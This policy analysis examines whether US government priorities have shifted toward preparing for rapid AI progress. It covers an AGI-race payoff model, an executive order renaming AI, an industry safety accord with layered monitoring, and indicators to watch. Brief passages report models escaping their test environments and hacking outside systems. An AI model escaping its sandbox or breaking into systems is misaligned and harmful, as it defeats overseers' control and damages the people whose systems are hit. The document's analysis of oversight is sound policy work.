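In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) draw on a RAND exercise about AI that helps people make dangerous viruses. They recommend biological surveillance, monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence.

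Knowing how fast AI is advancing is valuable in itself. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in another RAND exercise, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. If officials spend the first day of a crisis meeting arguing over whether a rival is three months or three years from AGI, they have one less day to respond. Participants also stressed that the government needs to understand frontier AI for itself.

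All of these measures cost money, and specialists hired for one office are unavailable to another. A "no-regret" measure is therefore one that is worth the money and staff it requires under every reasonable forecast. Simpler purchasing qualifies if agencies keep the important tests. An adoption project qualifies if it pays for itself within a year or two, or if the agency can replace the model cheaply. A ten-year contract for one company's model does not qualify, because it would be a poor purchase if AI advanced quickly.

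Other measures, such as an emergency law for AI or equipment that lets data centres run models but not train them, would have little use if progress stayed slow. They can still be worthwhile, as fire insurance is. The law would take only some legislators' time, so even a small chance of needing it would justify passing it. The equipment would cost far more, so it makes sense to fund research on it before paying to install it everywhere.

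### Choices a government cannot split

A government can hedge by dividing its budget between adoption and preparation in any proportion. Hedging works badly for decisions about publishing a model's weights, which it cannot publish only partly, or selling chips, which it cannot recall after the sale, because it has to act as though one forecast were right.

Racing to AGI is the most important example. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Neither knows the other's choice. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI and receives the larger payoff, but the other still benefits from using the technology later.

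Some invented numbers show how the model's logic works. Suppose developing AGI first is worth 12 and coming second is worth 4. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first and expects 8. If only one accelerates, it comes first. AGI from an accelerated programme also exposes both countries to extra risk, and the result depends on how much they think that risk costs:

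| | Extra risk costs each country 3 | Extra risk costs each country 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 8 each | 8 each |
| One accelerates | 9 for the faster country, 1 for the other | 6 for the faster country, −2 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 2 each |

When the risk penalty is 3, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of the 8 they would get if both held back. When the penalty is 6, a country does best by holding back if it trusts its rival to do the same, since 8 is better than 6. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it will accelerate too, since 2 is better than −2. Abraham and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that greater perceived risk makes cooperation more stable but does not guarantee it, and that the countries need some way to coordinate.

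Accelerating halfway may not help, because a country that did so could add to the danger and still come second. A government can hedge by protecting its laboratories, preparing its defences and working out how to verify an agreement, all of which would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. It can also postpone some irreversible steps, such as releasing a model's weights, until it knows more. Postponing a decision about whether to race is riskier, because the other country may accelerate in the meantime.

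## What would show that US priorities have changed?

A sign that a government has changed its priorities is informative if a government with the old priorities would be unlikely to give it. Statements are weak evidence, since an official who only wants to sell more AI can talk about superintelligence as easily as one who is preparing for it. Spending, legal duties and forgone business are stronger evidence because they require sacrifices. To double a testing budget, Congress has to find the money somewhere, and to block a model, an official has to deny an American company its sales.

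Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington has made preparing for a takeoff a high priority. With invented numbers, events over the next year should change that estimate by very different amounts:

| Event | Chance if priorities have changed | Chance if they have not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A presidential speech on superintelligence | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| A law requiring tests of unreleased models | 40% | 4% | 71% |
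| No such law | 60% | 96% | 14% |

The speech is hardly evidence of new priorities, because the president would probably give it either way. The absence of a law is weaker evidence than its passage, because Congress often fails to pass bills that a president wants.

Even when a government action hurts American companies, observers have to check whether it had a motive other than concern about rapid AI progress. Anthropic lost business when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June 2026. But the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic earlier that year over military uses of its models, so the action is hard to read as a sign of that concern alone.

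### A new name for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump had suggested the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his social media followers, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order mentions no other consultation.

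The new term, Super Intelligence, has the same legal meaning as AI, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*. Federal law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. An email spam filter meets that definition, so it now counts as Super Intelligence. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to consider.

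By the test above, the order provides almost no evidence about US priorities. The government gave up little by issuing it, and an administration with no interest in takeoff could have done the same to promote American technology. The order's stated justification is promotional, with praise for systems that "unlock new forms of creativity". Giella reports that Trump did express slight concern on 4 December, when he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful".

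Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the old term. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models close to superintelligence in the usual sense.

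Analysts sometimes count words in official documents to see what a government is worried about, but the order makes this unreliable for "superintelligence". Counts of the term would jump in October 2026 because of documents about chatbots, science grants and software exports, while counts of "AI" would fall even if agencies were using more AI. Searching for "loss of control" or "automated AI research" would work better, although officials can also use those terms without changing policy.

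### The accord with the companies

On the same day, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

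1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

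If a model under test got onto the internet, the first layer should raise an alarm and the second should confirm that the alarm works. The auditor would test the whole arrangement, and the directors would ask why it happened. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires the company to tell the government.

The accord imposes no regulatory requirements or penalties. According to Basu, Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

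Critics say the accord leaves the industry to regulate itself after a series of safety failures. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to go much further by pausing work on advanced AI and banning superintelligence. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* gave critics fresh evidence when it reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and an independent board committee might make it harder for managers to ignore internal controls, so the accord could reduce some risks. But it is weak evidence that the government's priorities have changed, because the government gave up nothing and took on no new duties.

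### From a promise to a deadline

Trump followed the accord on 4 October by creating a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its other members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and would protect Americans' interests. That purpose is broad enough to fit either spreading AI or preparing for rapid progress.

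The group adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group began with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

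A task force takes up senior officials' time, so it is somewhat stronger evidence of a change in priorities than a new name. The deadline could become much stronger evidence if a company missed it and lost federal contracts as a result, because the government would have given up something to enforce a safety measure. The auditors' access matters just as much, because an auditor who sees only the products on sale will learn little about whether a takeoff has begun.

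### Indicators to follow

The next table lists where a change of priorities would probably appear. For each change, the last column gives a reason that has little to do with takeoff.

| Indicator | Position in December 2026 | Change that would count | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $11m budget, 20–30 staff, no statute | A law establishing it, with at least $50m a year and staff to test advanced models | The money is for promoting exports and adoption |
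| Testing before release | Voluntary, though officials have used export controls to restrict models | A legal duty with penalties and published criteria | Officials want leverage over companies they dislike |
| Models used only inside companies | No general federal duty to report on them | Compulsory, regular reports on how much AI research AI does | The reports cover only hacking and similar incidents |
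| Security of model weights | The Pentagon has to write requirements for its contractors | Required protection against foreign states at every frontier company, with inspections | Ordinary rules for handling secret data |
| Government claims on compute | Mainly its own supercomputers | Computing time reserved for safety tests and emergencies | The machines are for science or office work |
| Emergency plans | Instructions to include AI in plans for cyber incidents | A published plan that says who decides what, and exercises with the companies | A plan for ordinary cyberattacks with a new title |
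| Talks with China | No agreement to limit AI development | Negotiations over limits that both sides could verify | Talks about trade or chip sales |
| Fallback for public systems | Voluntary guidance for utilities | Rules, money and drills for running essential services without AI | Routine protection against power cuts |

Changes in several rows would be stronger evidence that priorities have changed than a change in one, unless a single event, such as a large cyberattack, caused them all.

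Congress could expand CAISI to promote AI, so a bigger CAISI would not by itself show that US priorities have changed. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, asks Congress to put CAISI into law and give it $50 million to $100 million a year. CAISI has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while Britain has committed more than $330 million to its equivalent. The institute wants CAISI to test models, but also to help agencies adopt AI agents, support AI exports and fight foreign regulations. It wants a statute partly to stop a future administration from giving CAISI work on diversity.

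Part of the same proposal would count as preparation. CAISI would receive confidential reports from companies about where AI development is heading, and would brief national security leaders every quarter. Its job advertisements and publications could show which kind of CAISI Congress had funded. Federal salaries are capped at about $250,000, while the institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. Exempting people who test frontier models from the cap would suggest that Congress took the testing seriously.

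Congress had three serious proposals for compulsory testing in early December: the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

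Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, so a better sign of changed priorities would be congressional leaders making time for a vote. A law's effectiveness would also depend on the quality of its tests. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems and of how the United States governs new risks.

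Reporting on internal models is probably the most informative row. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A government interested only in adoption would have little reason to ask for this information. For example, a hospital choosing a model for its patient records needs to know how often the model makes mistakes, but gains almost nothing from knowing what share of the developer's research is automated.

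Secure computing is easier to misread as a sign of changed priorities. In 2025 Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, bought 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for secret work. Its chief data officer knew of no other part of the Pentagon with as much computing power on classified networks. The America First Policy Institute wants the government to work with companies on data centres that are secure against foreign states and have at least 100,000 such chips, about 3,600 times as many as Central Command bought. The institute wants them mainly so that agencies can use AI on secret data, though they would also look impressive in two rows of the table. They would count as takeoff preparation if the government also reserved time on them for testing dangerous models, or offered companies a safe place to keep their weights.

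### Signs of a move the other way

The clearest sign that Washington cared less about rapid AI progress would be a larger budget for adoption and a smaller one for testing. The administration's 2027 request moves in the opposite direction, with $17 million more for CAISI and less for the factory advisers. But a request is weak evidence because Congress decides the final amount. The increase for CAISI is also only about 0.2% of what agencies have committed to AI contracts.

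Other signs would be quieter:

- Companies miss the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, and nothing happens to them.
- CAISI's testers spend most of their time on exports or on helping agencies install chatbots.
- Congress overrides state laws on AI safety without passing a federal one.
- The Pentagon's AGI committee reports late, or says that AGI is too distant to plan for.

These signs could also have innocent explanations. The administration might cut CAISI because the intelligence agencies had taken over its most sensitive tests, which is plausible now that their director leads the task force. Observers should check where the testers went before concluding that the government had lost interest.

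### Dates to watch

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for frontier developers to hire outside auditors | Access to unreleased models; consequences for companies that miss it |
| Around the end of 2026 | The annual defense act for 2027 | Security rules that reach beyond Pentagon contractors; money for the AGI committee |
| 3 January 2027 | A new Congress begins, and unpassed bills expire | Whether sponsors reintroduce the three testing bills and leaders schedule votes |
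| 31 January 2027 | The Pentagon committee's report is due | Costs, measurable goals and named decision-makers |
| 1 February 2027 | Legal deadline for the 2028 budget request | Money for testing compared with money for adoption |
| About 12 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end | Proposals for binding rules |
| 31 December 2027 | The Pentagon committee expires | Whether Congress extends it |

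The dates for the defense act and the budget are uncertain. Congress enacted the last defense act on 18 December 2025, and the White House proposed its 2027 budget only in April.

The Pentagon report is the best scheduled test of whether anyone in government has made detailed plans for AGI. According to the text AGORA reproduces, the committee must estimate costs and set measurable goals that can guide budgets. The Pentagon's chief financial officer is a member. If the committee has done its job, some of its conclusions should appear in the budget request due the day after the report. A report that recommends further study, followed by a budget with no money for it, would suggest that the Pentagon did not take the task seriously. Much of the detail may be in a classified annex, but the budget will still give some idea of what the Pentagon is prepared to pay for.

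### What could force a change?

Events in 2026 give some idea of how American policy responds to danger. In early June the government asked companies for voluntary access to new models, and ten days later it forced two models off the market. Companies then disclosed cases of models escaping their test environments, including four at Anthropic and others at Meta and OpenAI, Mascellino reports. The September accord included specific language about models that hack. In October the task force told companies to report incidents, and by early December it had set a deadline for auditors.

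Models that could break into computers led the government, in six months and without a new law, to go from asking for access to demanding audits by a fixed date. The demands closely followed the harm. Hacking has identifiable victims, and officials already knew what to ask for. Evidence that AI research is speeding up has neither advantage, so it will probably change policy more slowly unless someone connects it to an incident.

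Officials sometimes act on a warning before anyone is hurt. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineers could respond by replacing weak codes with stronger ones, but nobody has a similarly well-understood fix for an AI takeoff.

Several other events could change priorities, though not always towards preparation:

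- **An accident.** If an AI agent shut down a group of hospitals, Congress would probably write rules for hospitals. These might include backups and staff drills, which would be useful in any emergency. They would say little about takeoff unless they also covered models inside the companies.
- **A Chinese advance.** If a Chinese company took a clear lead, Washington might tighten security and claim more compute for national projects. It might also shorten tests to save time. If the Chinese model were cheap and open, officials could decide that the answer was to promote American exports harder.
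- **Job losses.** These would make adoption less popular and could bring money for retraining or limits on replacing workers. Such measures might slow the spread of AI without preparing the government for faster progress.
- **Public opinion.** Members of Congress attacked Huang at several hearings in the first week of December. Hashim and colleagues call it a remarkable shift that none of the three testing bills would override stronger state laws. Voters who are angry about electricity bills or chatbots for children may want quite different laws from people worried about takeoff, however, and a legislator can satisfy many of them without ever asking what an AI company is running in its own laboratory.
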